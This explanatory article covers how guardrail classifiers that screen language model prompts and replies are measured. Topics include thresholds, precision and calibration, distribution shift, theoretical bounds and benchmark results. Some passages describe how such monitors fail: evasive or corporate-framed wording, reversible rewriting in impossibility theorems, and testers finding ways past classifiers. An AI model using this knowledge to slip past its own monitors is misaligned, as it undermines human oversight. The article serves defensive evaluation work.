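# Keeping guardrail classifiers accurate as language model outputs change

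## What a guardrail classifier does and how its accuracy is measured

A guardrail classifier is a program that scores text for breaches of a safety policy, the written rules defining harmful content. It runs alongside a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It is either a separate model or a small add-on to the main one. Developers also train the main model to refuse harmful requests, but in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) judge that training too fragile to rely on alone. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all run classifiers as an additional safeguard.

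Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) argue in *Llama Guard* that the tools websites already used to moderate comments were poorly suited to screening chatbot conversations, because each enforced one fixed policy and none distinguished users' requests from chatbots' responses. Their replacement, Meta's Llama Guard, set a pattern that many later guardrails follow.

### From score to decision

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about sleeping pills and the chatbot drafts a reply. The guardrail checks the draft against the policy before the user sees it. Qwen3Guard, a family of open guardrail models from Alibaba's language model team, Qwen (2025), uses eight categories of harm for outputs, including violence, self-harm and copyright violation. It also grades content as safe, unsafe or "controversial", which means that whether the content is harmful depends on the context or the application.

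The check produces a number. Llama Guard is itself a language model, so it works by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. Its input holds the policy, the conversation and an instruction to answer "safe" or "unsafe", and the score is the probability of "unsafe" as the first token. A language model spreads its probability over a whole vocabulary, so Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, keep only the raw values z for the two label words and rescale them:

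score = e^z(unsafe) / (e^z(unsafe) + e^z(safe))

The system then compares the classifier's score with a threshold. Under the rule in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur et al., 2025), it releases the reply if the score is at or below the threshold and withholds it otherwise. A reply that scores 0.62 is therefore withheld at a threshold of 0.5 but released at 0.7, even though the classifier is the same. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser et al., 2026) uses a threshold of 0.5 throughout. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026), from Anthropic, based its threshold on the number of interruptions the team would accept, setting it so that the classifier flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

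How to handle a flagged item is a separate choice. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes several outcomes in one product. Requests about offensive hacking techniques, and a large fraction of those about biology that could serve good or bad ends, go to a less capable model, with a notice to the user. Attempts to extract the model's reasoning get no answer from any model. Some blocks cut off a reply that has already begun. These outcomes differ from an ordinary refusal, in which the main model itself declines, but Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* warns developers that their software receives both under the same "refusal" label.

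An operator can also send uncertain items to a person or a stronger model for review, which is called abstention. Kramár and colleagues do this with two thresholds. Text that scores below the lower one passes, text above the upper one counts as harmful, and a larger language model judges whatever falls between. In their tests on prompts about cyberattacks, this combination made fewer errors than the large model alone and used the large model for about 8% of items, though the error bars were wide.

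### Where in the conversation the check sits

In an example from Inan and colleagues, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and a chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. A classifier that checked only the prompt would let this exchange through, because the question is harmless even though the answer is not.

Prompt checks run before the main model uses any computing on a reply, but they have to classify a request without access to the reply. In June 2026, Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reported that the question "What is protein?" had triggered a switch to a weaker model, even though any sensible reply would have been harmless.

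A check on the output alone can misjudge a reply whose meaning depends on the user's message. "Yes, twice that amount is fine" could be about sugar in a cake or about sleeping pills, and only the question shows which. An exchange check classifies the user's message and the reply as one item. Much of what researchers call "response classification" is close to this, since the classifier also receives the prompt. Liu and colleagues describe a prompt check as estimating p(Y | X), the probability of label Y given message X, and a response check as estimating p(Y | X, R), where R is the reply.

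Cunningham and colleagues compared an exchange classifier with an older pair of classifiers, one for inputs and one for outputs alone. Paid testers found 13 serious ways past the older pair in 695,000 attempts and 2 past the exchange classifier in 226,000. That is about half the rate, but the exchange classifier used about 50% more computation. At the older pair's rate, testers would have been expected to find only about four ways past in 226,000 attempts. The difference between four and two is weak evidence that the exchange classifier is better, although there are other good reasons for its design.

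*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) sorts guardrails by whether they act before, during or after generation, and by whether they judge single tokens, a whole prompt or reply, or the full session. Chatbots usually show their replies as they write them, so a check on the finished reply has all the context but comes too late if the user has been reading along. A check at every token comes earlier but is made on fragments that may not mean anything yet. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) runs a check after each sentence. It holds the sentence in a buffer, scores everything written so far while the main model writes the next one, and releases the sentence only if it passes. Averaged over five test sets, it caught 90.5% of unsafe replies within two sentences. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) describes a classifier that instead estimates from the opening of a reply whether the rest is likely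 to turn harmful.

Accuracy measured at one point in a conversation does not carry over to another. For example, checking a reply as it streams creates more chances for a false alarm, because a safe reply has to pass many checks instead of one. On a test set that Yu and colleagues built, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard model had an F1 (a combined score, defined below) of 95.3% on complete replies. When it checked growing portions of replies from the same set, it raised at least one false alarm on 45% of the safe ones. Qwen designed that version for complete replies, and the version it makes for streams had a false alarm rate of 13%.

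### Four families of detector

Fine-tuned text classifiers are small models that process a whole passage at once and return a score for each label. GLiGuard, for example, has 0.3 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Its developers, Zaratiana and colleagues, compared it with guard models of 7 to 27 billion parameters. GLiGuard's average F1 on prompts was 87.7%, compared with 89.4% for the best larger model, and its delay was up to 17 times shorter.

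Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard are general language models that developers fine-tuned, or trained further, on labelled conversations. Inan and colleagues divided about 14,000 labelled prompts and responses between training and testing Llama Guard. Qwen trained Qwen3Guard on more than a million samples, including synthetic data, meaning examples that a language model wrote or labelled. The training labels and the text of the instruction both convey the policy to the classifier, so an operator can reword the policy in the instruction without training a new classifier.

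A third option is to give a general model the policy and ask it for a verdict. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models tuned for this task and contrasts them with traditional classifiers, which are trained on examples without the rules behind them. The approach is flexible but takes more computing time, and in some launches OpenAI used up to 16% of its total computing for this kind of safety reasoning. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still perform better. Tuning also made only a small difference on ToxicChat, a set of messages that people typed into a public chatbot. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* gives an F1 of 79.3% for the larger tuned model and 76.7% for the general model it was built from.

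A probe is a small classifier that takes the main model's activations as input instead of text. Activations are the numbers the model computes on the way to each next token. Since the main model has to compute them anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) found that probes performed comparably to medium-sized language model monitors while using about a millionth of the computation. However, a probe needs access to the main model's internals. If the operator replaces the main model, the old probe's inputs no longer exist in the form it was fitted to, whereas a text classifier can still run.

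### Counting the errors

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 replies, 100 are harmful. A classifier flags 90 of the harmful replies and 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Its recall, the share of harmful replies that it flags, is 90%, and the 10 it misses are false negatives. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless replies that it flags, is 1%. Its precision, the share of flagged replies that are harmful, is 90 out of 189, or 48%. Its flag rate, the share of all replies that it flags, is 1.89%. The flag rate is the only one of these figures that an operator can calculate without knowing which replies were harmful.

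With r for recall, f for the false-positive rate and π for the base rate (the share of all traffic that is harmful), the same arithmetic gives a general formula:

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1−π))

The top line is the harmful traffic that the classifier catches. The bottom line adds the false alarms, and the total is the flag rate. When harm is rare, r multiplies a sliver of the traffic and f multiplies nearly all of it, which is how a tiny f can swamp the true detections. These are the results for a classifier with 90% recall:

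| Base rate | Precision if f = 1% | Precision if f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 90.9% | 99.0% |
| 1% | 47.6% | 90.1% |
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 47.4% |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 8.3% |

As a rule of thumb, half the flags are false when the false-positive rate roughly equals the base rate. Better recall barely improves precision. At a base rate of 0.1% and a false-positive rate of 1%, perfect recall would raise precision only from 8.3% to 9.1%. A later section shows the same pattern in real logs.

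Small false-positive rates are also hard to measure. XSTest, a popular hand-written test, contains 250 safe prompts with alarming words. These are hard negatives, harmless examples that closely resemble harmful ones. A classifier that wrongly flagged one in a thousand such prompts would most likely make no mistakes on the whole set, so the test probably couldn't distinguish it from a perfect classifier.

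Lowering the threshold catches more harm but raises more false alarms, and the right balance depends on the product. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, produced in partnership with the guardrail maker Nvidia, suggests favouring recall for child safety or clinical tools and tolerating some misses in consumer chat.

Researchers often combine precision and recall into one number, F1, which is their harmonic mean: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). F1 is high only when both are high. Because it includes precision, it depends on the share of harmful replies in the test set. The classifier in the example has an F1 of 0.62 on its 10,000 replies, but would have 0.94 on a set that was half harmful, with the same recall and false-positive rate. F1 also differs between prompts and outputs. In Qwen's comparison, the guard model PolyGuard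 had an average F1 of 87.0% on seven English prompt tests and 74.0% on seven response tests.

ROC-AUC doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. The ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold, and the area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Neither axis depends on the base rate, so when harmful items are rare, a classifier can have an excellent ROC-AUC even though most of the items it flags are harmless. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, warned that readers of ROC curves misjudge reliability when harmless items far outnumber harmful ones, and recommended plotting precision against recall.

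Calibration is the match between a classifier's stated confidence and how often it is right. Of all the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. The standard gauge, expected calibration error, sorts verdicts into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (items in bin / all items) × |accuracy in bin − confidence in bin|

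Liu and colleagues measured the calibration error of nine guard models on twelve public test sets. The lowest average error was 14.4% on prompts and 11.4% on responses, and many of the models gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence. Even a model that classified well could be poorly calibrated. On prompts written to get past safeguards, WildGuard reached an F1 of 92.8% but had a calibration error of 34.9%. Poor calibration matters most for abstention, because a classifier that is nearly always highly confident will abstain on few of its mistakes.

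### Shift, evasive wording and scarce labels

Inan and colleagues found that Llama Guard scored 0.945 on prompts from the dataset they had built and 0.626 on ToxicChat. The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect and random guessing scores the share of prompts that are harmful. ToxicChat's messages came from a different source, about 7% of them were harmful compared with about 48% in the first dataset, and its annotators used a different definition of harm. All three are forms of distribution shift, a difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it classifies in use, but they reduce accuracy in different ways and need different fixes.

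Covariate shift occurs when the text a classifier is given changes but the rules for classifying it stay the same. For example, a company might upgrade its chatbot, and replies that used to be three sentences long might become three pages long. Kramár and colleagues found a similar problem with inputs, where probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones.

Label shift is a change in the share of harmful text. A homework helper may get more messages about self-harm in exam weeks than in September, in much the same words as before. Recall and the false-positive rate can then hold steady while precision changes, as the table above shows. Making the main model safer can also cause label shift. If a new version writes fewer harmful replies, the precision of an unchanged output classifier falls.

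The definition of harm can also change, which is called concept shift. If a gaming forum bans talk of cheating that it used to allow, posts that were correctly labelled harmless last month become violations. A traditional classifier then needs new labels and retraining, as OpenAI points out, while a model that takes the policy as input needs only a new policy. Qwen's results show how much the definition can affect measured accuracy. Its 8-billion-parameter model can count "controversial" prompts as unsafe or as safe. Counting them as safe raised its F1 on ToxicChat from 68.9% to 82.8%, but lowered it on the Aegis test set from 91.4% to 76.0%.

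Shift is the first of three difficulties that the following sections examine. Another is evasive wording, which keeps harmful content from looking harmful. It can be deliberate, as when someone uses code words, or accidental, as when a harmful reply happens to be polite, well organised and written in the tone of a textbook.

The remaining difficulty is a shortage of labelled examples, especially of harmful outputs. Models with safety training seldom write them, so the Qwen team had to generate unsafe replies with base models, which have not had that training. Of the 13,997 labelled responses in the Llama Guard dataset, 96 concerned suicide and self-harm. Inan and colleagues kept a random quarter of the data for testing, which leaves about 24 such responses, so one more miss would lower measured recall in that category by about four percentage points. The proportions in the training data also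 matter. When the Qwen team doubled the share of safe examples, the resulting model let through borderline items that the earlier one had flagged. These problems make each other worse, because new labels are needed when outputs shift, and evasive wording keeps the items that most need labelling out of the flagged pile, where an operator would normally look for them.

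## Theory: what can be guaranteed when outputs change

When a company updates its chatbot, it usually has labelled replies from the old version and a growing number of unlabelled replies from the new one. Before anyone labels the new replies, the company wants to know how often its guardrail classifier will be wrong about them. This is a case of domain adaptation, the problem of using a classifier on data from a different source than its training data. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) proves the best-known theorem about this problem. One of its examples is a spam filter that is trained on some people's email and has to work for a new user, much as a guardrail has to work for a new chatbot version.

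### The domain-adaptation bound

The theorem puts an upper limit, or bound, on a classifier's error on new data:

new error ≤ old error + ½d + λ

A further term accounts for sampling error and shrinks as the unlabelled samples get larger. The old error is the share of the old chatbot's replies that the classifier gets wrong, such as 0.03 if it misjudges 3 in 100.

The distance d measures how far the old and new text differ, but only in ways that matter to classifiers of the type in use:

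d = 2 × the largest value, over all pairs h and h′, of |P_new(h ≠ h′) − P_old(h ≠ h′)|

Here h and h′ are any two classifiers of that type, and P(h ≠ h′) is how often they disagree. Suppose one flags every reply that contains computer code and the other flags nothing, so they disagree only on replies with code. If 5% of the old chatbot's replies contained code and 45% of the new one's do, half the distance is at least 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40, even if code has nothing to do with harm.

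The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error, on old data plus new data, that any single classifier can achieve. It is large when the definition of harm has changed. If a fifth of the gaming forum's posts were about cheating when it banned the subject, any single classifier misclassifies those posts either before the ban or after it, so λ is at least 0.2.

The proof compares the guardrail with the best joint classifier, h*. On new replies, the guardrail can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most ½d higher on new replies than on old ones. On old replies, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these facts gives the bound, where λ is the sum of h*'s error rates on old and new replies.

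An operator can't calculate λ without labels for the new data, and as Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge, anyone with enough of those labels would not need to adapt an old classifier. The distance can also be so large that the guarantee is useless. If the new chatbot's replies are all longer than the old one's, a classifier that looks only at length separates them perfectly, ½d reaches 1, and the theorem guarantees only that the error is no more than 100%. In experiments on classifying Amazon reviews as positive or negative, the distance alone was well above one half, the error rate of guessing, when the old data were book or DVD reviews and the new data were clothing reviews. That figure was an underestimate, because finding the classifiers that differ most is computationally intractable. The estimated distance was still useful for comparison, since training on more distant products led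 to more errors.

The bound is even less useful for choosing a threshold. Moving the threshold changes the old error, but d and λ are the same for every classifier of the type. The threshold with the lowest bound is therefore always the one that made the fewest errors on old replies, however much the chatbot has changed. Overall error is also a poor measure when harm is rare. If 1% of new replies are harmful, a classifier that flags nothing has an error of 1%, so even a bound of 5% allows a recall of zero.

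Later bounds have similar problems. *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (Breitholtz and Johansson, 2023) reviews 25 of them. Twenty-two contained a term that nobody can estimate without new labels, and none of the original papers had computed its bound in full. Breitholtz and Johansson computed four bounds on two image tasks under deliberately favourable conditions, and all four exceeded 100%. Using part of the training data to give the calculation a better starting point made some of them informative.

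Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) got a tighter bound in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* by making an extra assumption. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the first on old data and disagree with it as much as possible on new data. The increase in disagreement between the two classifiers replaces ½d + λ. The bound is valid if the first classifier's disagreement with the true labels increases no more than its disagreement with the critic, which held almost every time on their image benchmarks. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) notes that the bound's accuracy depends critically on estimating the disagreement with the critic well, and identifies a flaw in the objectives researchers use to train the critic. Evasive wording would make the assumption less likely to hold, because the critic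 works from features that the network learned on old data and may be unable to detect harm that those features don't capture.

### Identical text, different accuracy

Suppose a company's policy allows tables of maximum medicine doses only for health professionals. The company runs one product for pharmacists and another for teenagers, and nothing in the text shows who is asking. Both products produce the same 1,000 replies. The classifier correctly flags the 50 violent replies. It passes the 100 dose tables, which were absent from its training data, and the 850 harmless replies.

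| | Pharmacists | Teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 5% | 5% |
| Harmful replies | 50 | 150 |
| Recall | 100% | 33% |
| Accuracy | 100% | 90% |

The scores, the flag rate and the embeddings (the lists of numbers a model uses to represent text) are the same in both products, so an alarm built on unlabelled scores would go off in both or in neither.

In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved a general limit on estimating a classifier's accuracy on new data. Without assumptions about the classifier, its accuracy can be worked out only if the old labelled data, the new text and the assumptions about the shift together determine how likely each label is for each new text. Without such assumptions, estimating accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best possible classifier.

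Assuming either covariate shift or label shift is enough to estimate a classifier's accuracy after outputs change, but the operator has to know which one has occurred. For example, a classifier has 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate, and 10% of the replies it checks are harmful. It flags 18% of replies, and half of those flags are right. After the language model is updated, the classifier flags 26%, and the operator records only this flag rate. Under label shift, recall and the false-positive rate stay the same, so the share of harmful replies must have doubled to 20%, and 69% of flags are right. Under covariate shift, which in this simple setting means that a flagged reply is as likely to be harmful as before, only 50% of flags are right. The operator can't tell from the flag rate which figure is correct. Garg and colleagues built an estimator that worked well on many image and language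 benchmarks, but they pointed out that it must fail on some kinds of shift.

Labelling the new data solves the problem. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) calculated how many labels are necessary. They study classifiers that return every label they cannot rule out. Such a guardrail would flag any reply for which it could not rule out "harmful". Two new settings can match in everything the operator observes and still need different thresholds, so collecting more unlabelled text does not help.

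Under their formula, an operator who wants 95% confidence of catching at least 90% of harmful replies, with an equivalent target for harmless ones, needs at least 42 labelled examples of each. If 1% of replies are harmful, finding 42 harmful ones at random means labelling about 4,200 replies. Raising both targets from 90% to 99% brings the minimum to 437 examples of each, or about 43,700 labels. With only the minimum, the threshold has to sit at the lowest score among the harmful examples, which could cause many false alarms. Halving the threshold's margin of error takes about four times as many labels.

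### Certificates for particular classifiers

Two studies from 2026 offer formal guarantees for guardrail classifiers themselves. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) certify an upper bound on a classifier's average error on prompt–response pairs. They fine-tune a very small add-on to an existing guardrail model. The bound combines the classifier's error on its labelled training pairs with a penalty that grows with the number of bits needed to describe the add-on. A short description leaves little room to memorise the training examples, so the training error is a better guide to the true error.

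For Llama Guard 3, Lamb and colleagues' method can shrink the description from 576 bits to 80. If a classifier misclassifies 10% of 10,000 labelled pairs, the formula gives an upper bound on its true error, with 95% confidence, of about 21% with the longer description and 14% with the shorter one. They obtained informative certificates across five guardrail models and four benchmarks. Each certificate assumes that the main model, its system prompt, its method of choosing words and the mix of users' prompts all stay the same. A chatbot update breaks that assumption, so the operator has to compute a new certificate from new labelled pairs.

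In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) tried to certify something closer to harm itself by proving that a classifier flags everything in a region of harmful content. Red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful content past a classifier, can show only that the attacks they tried failed. Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and tested them on toxic prompts but not on outputs.

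Their method begins at the classifier's last layer, where each prompt has become a list of numbers. They ran 10,000 harmful prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-generated hate speech, through each classifier and drew a box around the resulting points. The final step of the classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. The lowest score in the box is therefore at a corner that is easy to calculate:

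lowest total = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

The weights are wᵢ, the edges of the box are lᵢ and uᵢ, and b is a constant. If this corner scores above the threshold, every point in the box does.

No box passed, including the smaller boxes that Kezins and colleagues drew around clusters of prompts. This is limited evidence that the classifier fails on real prompts, because a box can contain large areas that correspond to no real prompt, and there is no way to turn the failing corner back into text. They reply that some of the harmful prompts they used to build the boxes already scored below the threshold, as low as 0.002. Those failures are real, but an ordinary test would have found them too, and a single box drawn around every prompt is bound to fail if the classifier misses even one.

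They also fitted smooth probability distributions to the points and calculated that 90% of the distribution lay above the threshold for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. The models ranked differently on an ordinary test of 200 prompts, where Llama had a ROC-AUC of 0.99, BERT 0.96 and GPT-2 0.82. Lowering BERT's threshold raised its coverage to 100%, but it then wrongly flagged 59 of the 100 harmless test prompts.

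The certificates cover only the last step of the classifier and assume that the earlier layers have put harmful prompts in the right place. For Llama, the single box contained only 23% of the harmful prompts held back for testing, so even a perfect certificate for that box would not have covered the rest. A guarantee about meaning would need a definition of harm that extends to text nobody has collected yet, but the definition here is a shape drawn around 10,000 examples of one kind of harm.

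### Impossibility theorems

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) presents two theorems about whether a perfect filter could exist. The first applies Rice's theorem, a classic result in computer science, to chatbots that write programs. It shows that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour is permissible. The proof assumes unlimited memory and programs of unlimited length, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that the result does not strictly apply to real computers.

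Their second theorem covers outputs of limited length. It assumes that the model can rewrite its text in any reversible way, that the user may be able to undo the rewriting, that the filter doesn't know how, and that rewritten harmful text still counts as harmful. Any text might then be harmful content in another form, so a consistent filter has to permit everything or nothing. The theorem doesn't apply if the last assumption is dropped and text is judged only as written, regardless of what a reader could recover from it. But such a policy would permit some content that its writers want to stop.

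The main theorem in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) is that, for some models, there are harmful prompts that no filter running much faster than the model can tell from innocent ones. The proof assumes that certain cryptographic puzzles can't be solved faster than intended, and that the filter has no access to the model's internals when in use. The theorem doesn't rule out probes, because they do have that access. It also leaves open what a detector as capable as the guarded model could do.

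Their theorem about outputs states that, for any model, there is a second model and a measure of harm such that the second model's outputs are harmful but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model and sees the prompt as well as the reply. Neither the model nor the filter can consult the measure of harm while running. However, the proof defines that measure to suit the model, whereas an operator writes a policy in advance, and many breaches of it are easy to recognise.

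Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their main theorem may behave in a contrived way. They respond that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have later led to real attacks, including the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from a system on the Ethereum blockchain. That is a good reason to distrust any promise of perfect filtering, but it doesn't show how often a particular guardrail fails.

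Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) make this limit precise in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*. If a model can produce every possible string of text, a perfect output filter exists exactly when some algorithm can decide whether any given string breaks the policy. If no such algorithm exists, every filter is wrong about infinitely many strings. But real outputs have a maximum length, so there are finitely many of them. A perfect filter therefore exists in principle as an enormous list of verdicts, though it may be impossible to build.

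A filter can also make infinitely many errors and still have a tiny error rate. If a finite set of outputs accounts for 99.9% of what a chatbot writes, a filter that passes only the permitted outputs in that set lets through nothing forbidden and wrongly blocks at most 0.1% of replies. Amer and colleagues prove that such a filter exists for any policy and any error rate above zero, although no general method can construct it for every policy.

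Dutt (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, tested filters on adversarial prompts and found that the rate of harmful outputs fell as the filters used more compute, then levelled off above zero. The theorems do not predict where the rate levels off, and a few wrong labels in the test data could alone keep a measured rate above zero.

A low average error rate also protects little against someone searching for the classifier's mistakes. If one use in 1,000 comes from an attacker who succeeds half the time, at least one use in 2,000 lets harmful content through, however well the classifier does on ordinary traffic. For policies that no algorithm can enforce exactly, Amer and colleagues recommend specifying a tolerated error rate for a particular pattern of use and kind of attacker, instead of requiring that the system never produce certain content.

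## Benchmark tests on unfamiliar data

An operator can find out how accurate a guardrail classifier is on text unlike its training data by testing it on such text, but can't work this out from theory. Public benchmarks are of limited use for this because developers can train on them. Tests are more informative when they use newly written examples or whole datasets that researchers kept out of training.

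### Ten models on public and new prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten publicly available guardrail models on 1,445 prompts. About 1,300 came from published collections of attacks and ordinary questions, and the other 145 were new. The models judged only prompts, not chatbot replies, so the results may not hold for output classifiers.

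Every model was less accurate on the new prompts. These are the results for six of them:

| Model | Accuracy on public prompts | Accuracy on new prompts | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 |
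| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 |

Besides being older, the public set has a larger share of harmless prompts (over a third, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones), so a model that passes nearly everything would do worse on the new set even if its recall hadn't changed. Young's totals imply that Qwen3Guard's recall did fall, from about 90% on the public prompts to about a third on the new ones.

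Young argues that the main basis for choosing a guardrail should be its ability to generalise, measured by the gap between its accuracy on public prompts and on new ones. But a poor classifier can also have a small gap, and random guessing would have none. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 correctly flagged only half of the harmful prompts and passed only two thirds of the harmless ones. Its successor, version 3.3, did about as well on the new prompts, given a margin of error of roughly 8 points, and was 29 points more accurate on the public ones, so an operator who chose by the smaller gap would pick version 3.2, the worse model.

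Some of the errors had little to do with judging harm. Developers often build guardrails from chat models, and two of the ten sometimes wrote a substantive answer instead of a verdict. Nvidia's Nemotron model did this in 13.6% of its responses, and Granite Guardian 3.2 did so in 11.1%. The wording of the instruction also affected the scores of weaker models. Google's ShieldGemma-2B scored from 48.6% to 69.3% under seven instruction templates, while Qwen3Guard varied by only one point.

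Young offers two explanations for the gap. One is overfitting, which here means a model has learned the style of published attacks instead of what makes them harmful. The other is leaked test data, where the benchmark prompts ended up in the training set. Young acknowledges that the test can't prove leakage.

Results from a later benchmark suggest that leakage is not the main cause. For *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) assembled 1,100 harmful prompts, of which at most 440 came from published datasets. They wrote some of the others by hand and generated the rest with a language model. Qwen3Guard-8B flagged 94.9% of the whole set. Even if it flagged every published prompt, it must have flagged at least 91% of the new ones.

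The more important difference is how the prompts were worded. Waibl and colleagues kept only unambiguous requests, while many of Young's new prompts sound like ordinary business or research. In one, someone who claims to work for a vendor asks how to get into the company's vendor database. The best model flagged a quarter of the 28 prompts with this kind of corporate framing. This is consistent with overfitting to blunt requests, but it could also mean that the models and the annotators define harm differently. Many safety policies have no rule against the vendor's question. Young's annotators agreed closely with one another, so the labels are consistent, but Qwen's policy might not produce the same ones.

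A test set can favour a classifier that has never seen any of its items, as Waibl and colleagues found with their own benchmark. In the first run, a small model from the French company Mistral detected about 97% of harmful prompts, the best result by a wide margin. A modified Mistral model had generated the synthetic prompts, and the team suspected that the small model was detecting traces of that model's style. When they had an unrelated model paraphrase the 380 synthetic prompts, the small model's score dropped to 94%, and no other score changed materially.

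### GuardZoo and the case for specialists

Another way to test a classifier on unfamiliar data is to hold out entire datasets. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) does this with GuardZoo, a benchmark of 32,460 samples drawn from nine existing safety datasets. The samples include single prompts, conversations and records of agents, which are language models that take actions such as sending email. The published scores don't separate the single prompts from the rest.

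The nine datasets used different names and definitions for harm, so the team merged them into 15 categories and relabelled every sample. Three language models, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, first labelled each sample independently. The team accepted their answer for the 20,133 samples where all three agreed on whether the sample was unsafe and which categories it violated. Trained annotators decided the remaining 12,327. People therefore settled only 38% of the labels in GuardZoo, which Mo and colleagues call human-annotated. Where all three models made the same mistake, the benchmark's label is wrong, and a classifier that repeats the mistake is scored as correct.

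Mo and colleagues argue that a single model handles different harms less well than specialists do, because each kind of harm needs its own dividing line between safe and unsafe. To test this, they trained specialists for five groups of harms and compared them with single models trained on all 15 categories. The scores below are F1, averaged over the categories in each group:

| Group of harms | Specialist, 0.6B parameters | Single model, 0.6B | Single model, 8B |
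|---|---|---|---|
| Agent safety | 94.4% | 80.6% | 83.1% |
| Cybersecurity, copyright and secrets | 83.7% | 80.6% | 81.4% |
| Physical harm and self-harm | 78.6% | 73.1% | 78.3% |
| Non-violent misconduct | 81.5% | 82.6% | 82.8% |
| Hate, sexual content and misinformation | 70.7% | 68.9% | 74.2% |

The advantage is large only for agent safety. Agent records look quite different from chat, with tool calls and results between the messages, so they may be easy for a dedicated model to recognise. For the last two groups in the table, the larger single model did better than the small specialist.

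RouteGuard, the system that Mo and colleagues built from these specialists, starts with a router, another fine-tuned model that identifies which groups of harm a conversation might contain. If it identifies none, the system returns "safe" without running any specialists. Otherwise, each relevant specialist lists the violations it finds, and the system combines the lists. On data from the same sources as its training set, the largest version reached an F1 of 91.5% for telling safe from unsafe, compared with 91.4% for the best single model. Its average F1 across the 15 categories was 71.0%, compared with 70.5%. These differences are too small to justify a more complicated system.

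For the harder test, Mo and colleagues withheld two of the nine sources, ToxicChat and a moderation dataset from OpenAI, and used them only for evaluation:

| System | F1, familiar sources | F1, held-out sources | Accuracy, held-out sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| RouteGuard-8B | 91.5% | 66.3% | 87.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, fine-tuned | 90.5% | 66.1% | 84.8% |
| ShieldGemma-9B, fine-tuned | 90.9% | 65.6% | 83.9% |
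| Qwen3Guard-8B, fine-tuned | 91.3% | 36.9% | 81.5% |

F1 fell partly because harm is rarer in the held-out sources, which lowers the score. Together, the accuracy and F1 figures imply that 15% to 24% of the held-out samples were harmful, compared with 51% of GuardZoo as a whole. But rarity can't explain Qwen3Guard's result, because the same figures imply that it caught only 23% to 35% of the harmful samples. Four systems that scored within about one point of each other on familiar data were nearly 30 points apart on the held-out data, so scores on familiar data did not predict which would fail.

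RouteGuard did far better than a single Qwen3Guard model of the same size, even though its parts are all Qwen3Guard models, which supports the use of specialists. But a single Llama Guard model had almost the same F1 as RouteGuard, catching more harmful samples but raising more false alarms. RouteGuard had a clearer advantage in identifying the type of harm, with an F1 pooled over all categories of 53.0%, compared with Llama Guard's 46.4%. This matters if an operator handles self-harm differently from fraud.

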